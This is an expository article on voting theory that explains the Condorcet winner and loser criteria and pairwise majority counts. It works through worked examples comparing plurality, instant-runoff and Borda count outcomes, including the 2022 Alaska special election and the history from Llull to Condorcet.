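# The Condorcet winner, the Condorcet loser, and rankings that respect pairwise majorities

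## Ballots, pairwise comparisons and the majority graph

Voting theory is the study of rules for turning many people's opinions into one decision. With two options, the natural rule is a majority vote. For three or more, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proposed in 1785 to apply the majority vote to the options two at a time. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in these comparisons, and a Condorcet loser is one that loses to every other option. The Condorcet winner criterion requires a voting rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and the Condorcet loser criterion requires that it never elect the Condorcet loser. The extended Condorcet criterion applies to rules that rank all the options. If majorities prefer every member of one group to every option outside it, the ranking must place the whole group above the rest.

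Plurality, the most familiar voting rule, violates all three of these criteria, even though they can seem too obvious to need a defence. Pairwise majorities can also form a cycle, so that no ranking agrees with all of them. To explain why, we need a few tools for reading ranked ballots.

### From rankings to pairwise counts

Voting theorists call the options alternatives. They may be candidates for mayor or, in an example from *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* (Zwicker, 2016), different amounts to spend on a new firehouse. Each voter lists the alternatives from best to worst. Such a list is a linear order, meaning it is complete (of any two alternatives, the voter puts one above the other), transitive (if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z) and free of ties. Three alternatives allow six linear orders, four allow 24, and m alternatives allow m!, the product of the whole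 numbers from 1 to m.

A profile is the full list of the voters' rankings. Most rules treat all voters alike, so it is usually enough to know how many voters hold each ranking. The following profile of 21 voters, one of the oldest in the subject, comes from *On elections by ballot*, a 1784 memoir by the mathematician and naval engineer Jean-Charles de Borda.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
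|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 7 | a, c, b |
| 7 | b, c, a |
| 6 | c, b, a |

The pairwise count N(x, y) is the number of voters who rank x above y. The one voter in the top row and the seven in the second row rank a above b, so N(a, b) = 8. The other 13 rank b above a, so N(b, a) = 13. Likewise, N(a, c) = 8 and N(c, a) = 13, because the same eight voters rank a first and the other 13 rank it last. The one voter in the top row and the seven in the third row rank b above c, so N(b, c) = 8. The seven in the second row and the six in the last row rank c above b, so N(c, b) = 13.

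| | over a | over b | over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 8 | 8 |
| b | 13 | – | 8 |
| c | 13 | 13 | – |

One alternative defeats another when more voters rank it above the other than below it, and the two tie when the counts are equal. The margin of x over y is N(x, y) − N(y, x). Here b has a margin of 13 − 8 = 5 over a, so a has a margin of −5 over b.

The majority graph has one point for each alternative and an arrow from x to y whenever x defeats y. Miller (2015) warns in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that some works draw the arrows the other way round. For Borda's profile, the arrows run from c to b, from b to a, and from c to a. Two tied alternatives have no arrow between them. If the number of voters is odd and nobody ranks two alternatives as equals, ties cannot happen, so exactly one arrow joins every pair. Writing the margin on each arrow gives the weighted version of the graph.

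One election with ranked ballots can replace the three pairwise elections, provided that voters would choose the same way in real two-way contests. A voter who writes c, b, a has chosen c over b, c over a, and b over a. With m alternatives there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so ten candidates would need 45 separate votes. Borda saw this and preferred the single ranked ballot because it was more convenient.

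The pairwise counts do not always determine the profile. If two voters have the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, every pair ties, one vote to one. Every pair also ties if their rankings are b, a, c and c, a, b, but the first places then go to b and c instead of a and c. So the pairwise counts alone are not enough to apply a rule that depends on first places.

In the 21-voter example, the defeats form the linear order c over b over a, but this does not always happen. With an even number of voters, two alternatives may tie, and then the majority relation is not complete. The relation may also fail to be transitive, because majorities can form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is transitive.

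### Ties, blanks and two meanings of "majority"

Voters often leave some candidates unranked, and some elections let them rank two candidates as equals. If a voter ranks x and y as equals, the ballot counts for neither side of that comparison. The usual convention for unranked candidates is to treat them as below all the ranked ones and level with each other. With three candidates, a ballot that lists only b adds one to N(b, a) and one to N(b, c), and nothing to the contest between a and c. This convention is partly a guess, because a voter may leave out a candidate they dislike or one they have never heard of, and the count is the same in both cases.

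When ballots are incomplete, "majority" is ambiguous. Suppose that 9 of 21 voters rank a above b, 7 rank b above a, and 5 leave both off. Then a has more support than b, but less than the 11 votes needed for a majority of all voters. Miller distinguishes simple majority rule, under which x beats y if N(x, y) is larger than N(y, x), from absolute majority rule, under which N(x, y) must be larger than half the number of voters. The two rules agree whenever every voter has a strict preference between x and y and nobody abstains.

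A pairwise defeat requires a simple majority, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines the majority relation the same way. A good reason for this choice is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952: for two alternatives, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. It treats voters alike, it treats the alternatives alike, extra support never hurts an alternative, and any tie breaks if one voter changes sides, or starts or stops abstaining. Absolute majority rule fails the last condition if it counts a shortfall on both sides as a tie. With 9 votes for *a*, 7 against and 5 abstentions, neither side has the 11 votes it needs, and one more vote for *a* would still leave a tie. If the rule instead keeps the status quo in such cases, it no longer treats the alternatives alike.

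### Picking a winner and producing a ranking

Some voting rules take a profile and return a winner, or several if there is a tie. Others return a ranking of all the alternatives. Zwicker uses the standard names, "social choice function" for the first kind and "social welfare function" for the second, with ties allowed in the ranking. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, use a slightly different version of the second kind, the "preference function", which returns one or more rankings without ties. If two alternatives finish level, it returns rankings with both possible orders.

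A rule that ranks the alternatives also picks winners, namely those at the top. A rule that only picks winners needs a way to order the other alternatives before it can produce a ranking. Rules that compute scores can simply rank the alternatives by score. The Kemeny rule produces a ranking directly by finding the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. The distinction matters because the Condorcet winner and loser criteria concern who wins, while the extended criterion concerns the whole ranking.

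### Plurality, instant-runoff voting and scoring rules

Under plurality, the alternative with the most first places wins, and the rest of each ballot has no effect. In Borda's profile, 8 of the 21 voters rank a first, 7 rank b first and 6 rank c first. So a wins, although the other 13 voters rank it last.

Instant-runoff voting, also called ranked-choice voting, the alternative vote or the Hare rule, uses more of the ballot. If an alternative has more than half of the first places, it wins. Otherwise the officials eliminate the alternative with the fewest first places, transfer each of its ballots to the next remaining alternative on it, and check again. They need an extra rule for ties for the fewest first places. With the 21 voters, no alternative has the 11 first places needed to win, so c is eliminated, its six ballots go to b, and b beats a by 13 to 8.

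A positional scoring rule gives a candidate w₁ points for each ballot that ranks it first, w₂ for each that ranks it second, and so on down to w_m for last place, where w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_m and w₁ > w_m. The candidate with the highest total wins. Plurality is the positional scoring rule with points 1, 0, …, 0. The Formula One championship uses the same principle. Each race counts as a ballot, with 25 points for a win, 18 for second and 15 for third.

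The choice of points can reverse the ranking even when the ballots stay the same. In Borda's profile, let a first place earn 1 point, a second place s points, with s between 0 and 1, and a last place 0. Then a has 8 points, b has 7 + 7s and c has 6 + 14s. At s = 1/7 all three have 8 points. For any smaller s the order is a, b, c, and for any larger s it is c, b, a.

The Borda count is the positional scoring rule with equal steps, which gives m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on down to 0 for a last. Borda argued that when a voter ranks a, b, c, we have no reason to think the voter places b closer to a than to c, so the two gaps should count the same. This argument is weak on its own, since a lack of evidence that the gaps differ is hardly evidence that they are equal. But the same memoir contains a better argument, based on pairwise comparisons.

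On a single ballot, an alternative in place k has m − k others below it, and m − k is also the number of Borda points it receives there. So each point corresponds to one rival that the voter ranks lower. Add this up over all the ballots, grouping the points by rival, and the total for x is the number of voters who rank x above the first rival, plus the number who rank x above the next, and so on:

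Borda score of x = the sum of N(x, y) over every other alternative y.

Adding along the rows of the table of pairwise counts gives Borda scores of 8 + 8 = 16 for a, 13 + 8 = 21 for b and 13 + 13 = 26 for c. Counting by places gives the same numbers; c, for instance, has 6 first places worth 2 points each and 14 second places worth 1 each. Borda gave 3, 2 and 1 points, so his totals were 37, 42 and 47. Barnett points out in *The French Connection* (2020) that this adds one point per voter, or 21 points, to each alternative's total and leaves the differences unchanged.

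So the Borda count elects c, instant-runoff voting elects b and plurality elects a, all from the same 21 ballots.

For three alternatives, the Borda count is the only positional scoring rule that can be computed from pairwise counts, because such a rule needs equal steps between its points. The two small electorates in which every pair tied show why, with 1, s and 0 points given as before. In the electorate with the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, the alternatives a and c get 1 point each and b gets 2s. In the other, b and c get 1 each and a gets 2s. The pairwise counts are identical, so a rule that uses only those counts must give the same result in both electorates. That happens only if s is one half, which makes the steps equal.

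Borda scores can also be computed from margins instead of counts. Zwicker defines the Borda score of x as the sum of its margins over all its rivals, which for the 21 voters gives −10 for a, 0 for b and 10 for c. This produces the same order as the counts. It also handles ballots with ties, because a voter who ranks x and y as equals adds nothing to the margin between them. This is equivalent to dividing the points for the tied places equally among the tied candidates. Some elections use other conventions, such as giving every unranked candidate zero points, and the scores may then no longer match the pairwise margins exactly.

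### Borda and Condorcet

Borda and Condorcet therefore start from the same table. Borda adds up each row, so the size of every majority matters, while Condorcet's principle depends only on which side of each comparison is larger. Both favour c here, but they disagree on some other profiles.

Condorcet and Borda belonged to rival camps in the French Academy of Sciences. As its permanent secretary, Condorcet had Borda's memoir printed in 1784, then criticised its method in his own book a year later, naming its inventor only as "a celebrated Geometer". Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, found no evidence of a debate between them, and Barnett reports that no reply from Borda has been found.

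## The Condorcet winner and the Condorcet winner criterion

An alternative x is the Condorcet winner if the pairwise counts satisfy N(x, y) > N(y, x) for every other alternative y. In the majority graph, x then has an arrow to every other point. In Borda's profile of 21 voters, c is the Condorcet winner.

A profile has at most one Condorcet winner. If x and y were both Condorcet winners, each would defeat the other, so N(x, y) would be both larger and smaller than N(y, x), which is impossible. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, either because of ties or because the majorities form a cycle.

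### Weak Condorcet winners

An alternative x is a weak Condorcet winner if it defeats or ties every other alternative, so N(x, y) ≥ N(y, x) for every other y. A profile can have several. If there are two voters, one with the ranking a, b, c and the other with b, a, c, then a and b tie and both defeat c, so both are weak winners. Any two weak winners tie, since neither can lose to the other. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only weak winner, because every other alternative loses to it. If no two alternatives tie, every weak winner is a Condorcet winner.

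A weak winner need not defeat any other alternative. Suppose that one voter has the ranking a, b, c and another has b, c, a. Then a ties with both of its rivals, while b ties with a and defeats c by two votes to none. So a and b are both weak winners. Young and Levenglick call an alternative like a, which ties with all the others, "quasi-Condorcet". They also use a stricter version of the criterion, under which a rule must elect exactly the weak winners whenever there are any. Here it would have to declare a tie between a and b. The Borda count gives b three points, a two and c one, so it elects b alone. This violates Young and Levenglick's version but not the usual one, which concerns only strict Condorcet winners.

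### Majority favourites, plurality winners and Borda winners

A majority favourite is an alternative that more than half of the voters rank first. It is always the Condorcet winner, because those voters are enough to defeat each rival. A Condorcet winner need not be a majority favourite. In Borda's profile, c is the Condorcet winner although only 6 of the 21 voters rank it first.

Felsenthal (2010) lists the failure to elect a majority favourite as a special case of the failure to elect a Condorcet winner. Plurality and instant-runoff voting always elect a majority favourite, since more than half of the first places is enough to win under either rule. The Borda count can fail to elect one. If three voters rank the candidates a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, then a is first on three of the five ballots but gets 6 Borda points to b's 7.

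The plurality winner, the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner can be three different candidates, as in this profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c, d |
| 5 | a, c, b, d |
| 7 | b, d, c, a |
| 6 | c, b, d, a |

Here a has the most first places, with 8 against 7 for b and 6 for c. But c defeats a by 13 to 8, b by 11 to 10 and d by 14 to 7, so c is the Condorcet winner. The Borda scores are 24 for a, 44 for b, 38 for c and 20 for d, so b is the Borda winner. Both b and c get 13 votes against a, and c gets one more vote than b when the two are compared. But all 21 voters rank b above d, while only 14 rank c above d, and those seven extra points put b ahead.

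A Condorcet winner may have no first-place votes. Suppose three voters have the rankings a > d > b > c, b > d > c > a, and c > d > a > b. Everyone ranks d second, and d defeats each of the others by two votes to one. Under plurality, d gets no votes, and instant-runoff voting eliminates it in the first round. The Borda count elects d, with 6 points against 4 for each rival.

This example needs four alternatives. With only three, if nobody ranks x first, every ballot has one of its rivals, y or z, on top. Then x can defeat y only if more ballots have z on top than y, and can defeat z only if more have y on top than z, so x can't defeat both.

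### What the criterion requires

The Condorcet winner criterion requires a rule to elect only the Condorcet winner if a profile has one, and allows any outcome if it doesn't. The simplest rule that satisfies the criterion elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise declares a tie among all the candidates. A rule that used alphabetical order when there was no Condorcet winner would also satisfy it, so the criterion is hardly enough by itself to recommend a rule.

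Rules that satisfy the criterion are called Condorcet-consistent. For several of them the proof takes only a line.

| Rule | What it elects | Why a Condorcet winner always wins |
|---|---|---|
| Black's procedure | The Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the Borda winner | By definition |
| Copeland's rule | The alternative with the best record of pairwise wins minus losses | It has only wins, and every other alternative has at least one loss |
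| Minimax | The alternative whose worst defeat is smallest | It has no defeats, and every other alternative has at least one |
| Dodgson's rule | The alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner | It needs no swaps |
| Kemeny rule | The top of a ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters | If it were lower, swapping it with the alternative just above would reduce the disagreements |

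Nanson's rule also satisfies the criterion, though this is less obvious because it uses Borda scores. It eliminates every candidate whose score is below the average, recalculates the scores among those who remain, and repeats. For each pair of candidates, each voter gives one Borda point to the one they rank higher. With n voters and m candidates, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs and n points per pair, so the average score is n(m − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 points from each of its m − 1 comparisons, so its score is always above average, even if it isn't the highest. It therefore survives the first round, and it survives each later round for the same reason, since it still defeats every remaining candidate.

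Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, add to the list ranked pairs and the Schulze rule, two methods that use the sizes of the majorities to resolve cycles. Their own method, BallotRank, adapts the PageRank algorithm for ranking web pages. At its usual setting, it chose the Condorcet winner in all 18,345 polls and elections they tested that had one. This doesn't show that it satisfies the criterion, which requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner in every possible profile that has one. Todd and Volić can guarantee that only at a different setting, where the method gives every losing candidate a score of zero and no longer ranks the losers.

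Plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Borda count all have exceptions. So do rules that ask voters to grade the candidates instead of ranking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with five voters and grades from 0 to 4:

| Voter | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Voters 3, 4 and 5 all grade c above both a and b, so c is the majority favourite and therefore the Condorcet winner. Score voting elects the candidate with the highest average, which is a, with 2.6 against 2.4 for c and 1.8 for b. Majority judgement elects the candidate with the highest median, which is b, with 3 against 2 for the others. Approval voting, where voters mark as many candidates as they like, may or may not elect a Condorcet winner, depending on where each voter draws the line between approved and unapproved candidates.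 A ranking does not contain this information.

### Condorcet's 81 voters

The Borda count fails to elect c in the four-candidate profile above, but a scoring rule with different points might have elected c. Condorcet found a profile in which no choice of points elects the Condorcet winner.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 30 | a, b, c |
| 1 | a, c, b |
| 10 | c, a, b |
| 29 | b, a, c |
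| 10 | b, c, a |
| 1 | c, b, a |

The first three rows contain the voters who prefer a to b, and there are 30 + 1 + 10 = 41 of them. The other 40 prefer b. Against c, a has the 30 voters in the first row, the one in the second and the 29 in the fourth, so it wins by 60 to 21. So a is the Condorcet winner, by a single vote. (b defeats c by 69 to 12.)

Now count places instead:

| | First | Second | Last |
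|---|---|---|---|
| a | 31 | 39 | 11 |
| b | 39 | 31 | 11 |
| c | 11 | 11 | 59 |

With 1 point for a first place, s for a second and 0 for a last, where s is from 0 to 1, a gets 31 + 39s points, b gets 39 + 31s and c gets 11 + 11s. Since b leads a by 8(1 − s) points, b wins for every s below 1 and ties with a at 70 points each when s = 1. Every positional scoring rule for three alternatives can be put in this form by subtracting w₃ from each of the points and dividing by w₁ − w₃, which doesn't change the order of the candidates. So no such rule elects a alone.

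This is because, in the table of places, the two candidates have the same number of last places, b has eight more first places, and a has eight more second places. To put a ahead, a rule would have to give more points for second place than for first. But such a rule fails when every voter has the ranking a, b, c, because it puts b ahead of a.

The Borda count gives b more points than a, even though a majority prefers a to b, because the scores depend on where voters rank c, which the pairwise comparison between a and b ignores. On each ballot, whichever of a and b ranks higher gains two points over the other if c is between them, and one point if not. Of the 40 voters who prefer b to a, 10 place c in between, so b gains 30 + 2 × 10 = 50 points over a on their ballots. Of the 41 who prefer a to b, only one does, so a gains 40 + 2 × 1 = 42 points over b on theirs.

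The example extends to any larger number of alternatives. With the new ones at the bottom of every ballot, in any order, a is still the Condorcet winner, and b's total exceeds a's by 8(w₁ − w₂), which is never negative. So no positional scoring rule for three or more alternatives satisfies the criterion.

Peter Fishburn, an American mathematician, proved in 1974 that the Condorcet winner can finish far below second place. For any number m of candidates from three up, there is a profile in which at least m − 2 of them score above the Condorcet winner under every scoring rule that gives each place fewer points than the place above it. With ten candidates, the same profile can put the Condorcet winner ninth or tenth under every such rule.

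### Instant-runoff voting in Alaska and Burlington

Instant-runoff voting fails the Condorcet winner criterion because it eliminates candidates by their first-place votes, and a Condorcet winner may have too few to reach the last round. A Condorcet winner that does reach the last round wins, because a round with two candidates is a pairwise comparison.

This happened in Alaska on August 16, 2022, in a special election for the state's seat in the US House of Representatives. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, used the state's ballot records to reconstruct the profile:

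| First choice | Second choice | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Begich | Palin | 27,053 |
| Begich | Peltola | 15,467 |
| Begich | none | 11,290 |
| Palin | Begich | 34,049 |
| Palin | Peltola | 3,652 |
| Palin | none | 21,272 |
| Peltola | Begich | 47,407 |
| Peltola | Palin | 4,645 |
| Peltola | none | 23,747 |

Peltola had 75,799 first-place votes, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. Nobody had more than half of the 188,582 votes, so Begich was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,053 then went to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, who won the final round by 91,266 to 86,026.

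The pairwise counts give a different winner:

| Comparison | Result | Ballots with no preference |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 | 23,747 |
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 | 21,272 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 | 11,290 |

Begich defeated both rivals in head-to-head comparisons, so he was the Condorcet winner. More than 81,000 voters ranked him second, but the count never used those second choices because Palin and Peltola both stayed in until the end.

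*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) describes Begich as the choice of a majority of voters over Peltola. This is true of the voters who expressed a preference between the two, 52.5% of whom preferred him. But his 87,859 votes were only 46.6% of all ballots, so he had a simple majority over Peltola, not an absolute one. Peltola also had only a simple majority over Palin. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) notes that her final total was 48.4% of the first-round votes.

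To tie Begich head-to-head, Peltola would have needed the support of about 70% of the 21,272 voters who ranked only Palin. Among the Palin voters who named a second choice, 90% named Begich. Those who ranked only Palin may have had different views, but the difference would have to be very large to change the result.

Begich missed the final round by 5,163 votes, so changes that ought to be irrelevant could have altered the result. Graham-Squire and McCune imagine that 6,000 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had stayed at home. Palin would then have come last in the first round, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451. So by voting, these people helped to elect the candidate they liked least. Begich would also have won if 6,000 of the voters who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. This extra support would have made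 Peltola lose, because it would have come from Palin, the rival she needed to face in the final.

Clelland used the same ballots to model whether two other rules would have elected Begich. Under approval voting, any of the three candidates could have won, depending on how many voters approved their second choices. In her simplest model, where supporters of all three approve second choices at the same rate, Begich passes Peltola if a little more than a third of the voters with a second choice approve it. Based on approval elections in Fargo and St. Louis, Clelland thought it more likely that fewer would do so and that Peltola would still have won. Begich would almost certainly have won under the other rule, STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates from 0 to 5 and the two with the highest totals go to a pairwise runoff. But STAR voting does not satisfy the criterion either, because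 a Condorcet winner may fail to reach the top two.

Burlington, Vermont, had a similar result in its March 2009 mayoral election. Kurt Wright, a Republican, had the most first-place votes and would have won under plurality. Instant-runoff voting elected Bob Kiss, of the Progressive Party. But the Condorcet winner was Andy Montroll, a Democrat, who would have beaten either of them head to head. Cases like these are rare, and Todd and Volić found only these two in a set of 538 American ranked-choice elections.

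### From Llull to Condorcet

The idea of choosing a winner by pairwise comparison is about five centuries older than Condorcet's book. Ramon Llull, a philosopher and theologian from Majorca, described it in three texts on church elections. *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim, 2001) contains all three with translations. In the earliest, which Llull probably wrote before 1283, the electors are also the candidates. Two of them leave the hall, and the others say under oath which of the two is worthier. The winner gets a dot, and if the votes are equal, both get one. After every pair has been compared, the person with the most dots takes office.

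A candidate who wins every comparison always wins the election, because that candidate gets a dot from each comparison and everyone else misses at least one. Llull's counts differ slightly from modern pairwise counts because the two people being compared do not vote. Like Condorcet, he counted only who won each comparison, not by how much.

The method was slow. Llull's example with 16 candidates requires 120 comparisons, which Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate would have taken 10 to 20 hours. In his 1283 novel *Blaquerna*, the nuns of a convent choose seven electors, who compare nine candidates in 36 pairs. The winner is Natana, the nun who explained the method to the others. She is so unhappy about winning that she checks all 36 results for a mistake.

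In 1299 Llull proposed a faster procedure. Voters compare two candidates, eliminate the loser, and compare the winner with the next candidate, until only one remains. Nine candidates need only eight comparisons. A candidate who would defeat each of the others one-on-one still wins, whatever the order. Without such a candidate, the order can decide the election, and later candidates have an advantage. Hägele and Pukelsheim note that Llull overlooked this problem. He thought of an election as a way to discover God's choice, and may have assumed that there would always be a worthiest candidate.

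Llull proposed procedures that elect the Condorcet winner, but he did not state the criterion as a test for other rules. Condorcet came closer to doing so in 1785, when he used pairwise majorities to criticise Borda's method. He concluded that pairwise comparison was the method most likely to produce a correct result. Yet, as Barnett notes in her history for the Mathematical Association of America, he left it out of the draft constitution he wrote in 1792, although the draft contained a complicated system for electing delegates.

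The Scottish economist Duncan Black, whose book *The Theory of Committees and Elections* appeared in 1958, brought the idea back into modern theory. Felsenthal credits both Condorcet and Black with observing that a rule may fail to elect a Condorcet winner. In 1977 Young and Levenglick still wrote "Condorcet alternative", but "Condorcet winner" has since become the usual term. The concept was not named after Llull because scholars did not rediscover his text of 1299 until 1937 or announce the earliest one until 1959. According to the University of Augsburg, whose website hosts an edition of the three texts, writers on elections before 1990 ignored him completely and credited his system to Condorcet. Some now give him a share of the credit. Todd and Volić, for instance, call Copeland's rule the "Copeland/Llull method".

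## The Condorcet loser and the Condorcet loser criterion

An alternative x is the Condorcet loser if N(x, y) < N(y, x) for every other alternative y. Every other point in the majority graph then has an arrow to x. A profile has at most one Condorcet loser, because two of them would each have to lose to the other. Reversing every ballot reverses every pairwise result, so it turns a Condorcet winner into a Condorcet loser and vice versa.

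The Condorcet loser criterion requires that a rule never elect the Condorcet loser. In *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, Holliday (2026) uses a formal version that also forbids the loser from tying for first place. In *Scoring rules and preference restrictions*, Kamwa and Valognes (2016) call the election of a Condorcet loser the "Strong Borda Paradox", after Borda, who first objected to it.

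### Borda's complaint about plurality

In Borda's profile of 21 voters, the plurality winner a is the Condorcet loser, since it loses to both b and c by 13 to 8. It wins only because the 13 voters who rank a last split their first-place votes between b and c. Borda compared b and c to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

The second choices of a's eight supporters don't affect a's losses. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026) gives a version of the example in which all eight rank b second. This makes b the Condorcet winner instead of c, but a still loses both comparisons by 13 to 8.

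Borda also asked how many first places a plurality winner needs to be certain of having the highest Borda score too. In the worst case, its supporters all rank the same rival second, and all other voters rank that rival first and the plurality winner last. With m candidates, the plurality winner then needs more than (m − 1)/m of the votes, which is two-thirds for three candidates and three-quarters for four. If there are at least as many candidates as voters, it needs every vote. Borda thought this could justify Poland's practice of electing its king unanimously. More than half of the first places is enough to ensure that the plurality winner is not a Condorcet loser, since a candidate with a majority of first places is always the Condorcet winner.

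### Majority losers, Borda losers and last places

A majority loser is an alternative that more than half of the voters rank last. It is always the Condorcet loser, because those voters are enough to defeat it in every comparison. In Borda's profile, a is both a majority loser and the Condorcet loser. But a Condorcet loser can be an alternative that no voter ranks last. Suppose three voters have the rankings c > b > d > a, a > c > d > b, and b > a > d > c. All three rank d third, and d loses to each rival by two votes to one. Each rival is ranked last by one voter.

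The Borda loser, the alternative with the lowest Borda score, is not always the Condorcet loser. If all 81 voters in Condorcet's example reverse their ballots, a loses to b by 41 to 40 and to c by 60 to 21, so a is the Condorcet loser. But the Borda scores are 61 for a, 53 for b and 129 for c, so b is the Borda loser.

The candidate with the most last places can even be the Condorcet winner. Suppose seven voters rank three candidates, a, b and c. Four voters rank a first, and two of them rank b last while the other two rank c last. The remaining three voters rank a last. Then a has three last places and b and c have two each, but a beats each of them by four votes to three.

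### Why the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser

The proof uses the average Borda score, as the proof for Nanson's rule did. With n voters and m alternatives, this average is n(m − 1)/2. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 points from each of its m − 1 comparisons, so its total is below the average and it cannot have the highest score.

The Borda count may fail to elect a Condorcet winner but never ranks it last, because a Condorcet winner's Borda score is always above average. In Borda's profile, the average score is 21, the Condorcet winner c has 26 points, and the Condorcet loser a has 16.

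*Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules and the Strict Condorcet* (2025) uses the same comparison with points from m down to 1, which raises the average score to n(m + 1)/2. The proof also works for ballots with ties if each candidate's score is the sum of its margins over the others. The margin of x over y cancels the margin of y over x, so the scores add up to zero. A Condorcet loser has only negative margins, so its score is below zero, and a Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so its score is above zero.

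### How special the Borda count is

The Borda count is the only positional scoring rule that never ranks a Condorcet winner last, and the only one that never elects a Condorcet loser. According to Doi and Nakamura, J. H. Smith stated the first result in 1973. Fishburn and Gehrlein stated the second in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle* (1976).

Each result follows from the other. Suppose a scoring rule elects a Condorcet loser. If we reverse every ballot and the order of the gaps between successive point values, so that the gap between first and second place becomes the gap between the last two places, then the order of the total scores reverses. The same alternative is now the Condorcet winner and finishes last.

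For three alternatives, Doi and Nakamura give simple profiles that show why other scoring rules fail. The three places again earn 1, s and 0 points, so the Borda count has s = 1/2. In both profiles below, a loses to b and to c by a single vote.

| If s is below 1/2 | If s is above 1/2 |
|---|---|
| k + 1 voters: a, c, b | k voters: b, a, c |
| k voters: b, c, a | k voters: c, a, b |
| 2 voters: c, b, a | 1 voter: c, b, a |

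In the first profile, a has k + 1 points, b has k + 2s and c has 2 + s(2k + 1). Since 2s is less than 1, a is ahead of b, and it is also ahead of c if k is large enough. For s = 0.4 and k = 8, a wins with 9 points to 8.8 for each rival. In the second profile, a has 2ks points, b has k + s and c has k + 1, so a again wins if k is large enough. A first place and a last place together earn 1 point, while two second places earn 2s, so the two are equal only when s = 1/2. A smaller s favours candidates whom voters tend to rank first or last, and a larger s favours those whom voters tend to rank second.

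Okamoto and Sakai (2019), in *The Borda rule and the pairwise-majority-loser revisited*, found that with three alternatives and six voters, every scoring rule avoids the Condorcet loser. The loser can win at most two of the six votes against each rival. At best it has two first places, one first and two seconds, or four seconds, for a score of 2, 1 + 2s or 4s, where s is the score for a second place. None of these exceeds the average score of 2 + 2s, so the Condorcet loser cannot win outright, though it can share a three-way tie when s is 0 or 1. Okamoto and Sakai also showed that, for each scoring rule other than the Borda count, violations occur in every electorate above some size.

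Rules close to the Borda count elect the Condorcet loser less often. Doi and Nakamura quote earlier calculations for profiles with 101 voters and a Condorcet loser. Plurality elects the loser in 4.7% of these profiles, the rule with s = 0.2 in 1.3%, and the rule with s = 0.4 in 0.1%. The rate rises again above s = 0.5, reaching 4.5% at s = 1.

Doi and Nakamura proved that, with three or more alternatives, any two different scoring rules other than the Borda count each elect a Condorcet loser in some profile where the other does not. Plurality can therefore reject a Condorcet loser that the rule with s = 0.4 elects. Their construction yields, for example, a profile of 37 voters: 15 rank the alternatives a, c, b, 13 rank them b, c, a, and three each rank them b, a, c, then c, a, b, and c, b, a. Alternative a is the Condorcet loser because it loses to both b and c by 19 to 18. Plurality elects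 b, with 16 first places to a's 15, but at s = 0.4 a wins with 17.4 points to 17.2 for each rival.

### Rules that end in a runoff

A Condorcet loser can't win a pairwise contest, so it can't win under a rule that ends with one. This applies to instant-runoff voting and to plurality with a second round between the top two, provided people vote the same way in both rounds. An instant-runoff count may stop early because a candidate has more than half of the remaining votes, but that candidate would beat each of the others still in the count, so it is not the Condorcet loser.

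To rule out a Condorcet loser, the final contest must also count every voter's preference between the finalists. Under the supplementary vote, voters can mark only a first and a second choice. If neither choice reaches the runoff, the ballot doesn't count there, so a Condorcet loser can win.

Ties for elimination can also let the Condorcet loser win under instant-runoff voting. If we remove one of the seven voters with the ranking b, c, a from Borda's profile, b and c tie with six first places each, behind a with eight. If officials eliminate both at once, the Condorcet loser a wins by default. If they draw lots to eliminate only one, the other beats a by 12 to 8. Instant-runoff voting with this kind of random tie-breaking always satisfies the criterion.

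### Can instant-runoff voting elect the least popular candidate?

There are other ways to define the least popular candidate, and instant-runoff voting can elect some of these. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, give this example:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | a, b, c |
| 8 | b, c, a |
| 4 | c, a, b |
| 1 | c, b, a |

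The count eliminates c, which has only five first places, and a then beats b by 10 to 9. But a has the lowest Borda score (16, against 23 for b and 18 for c) and the most last places (9 of 19). Candidate a is not the Condorcet loser, because it defeats b.

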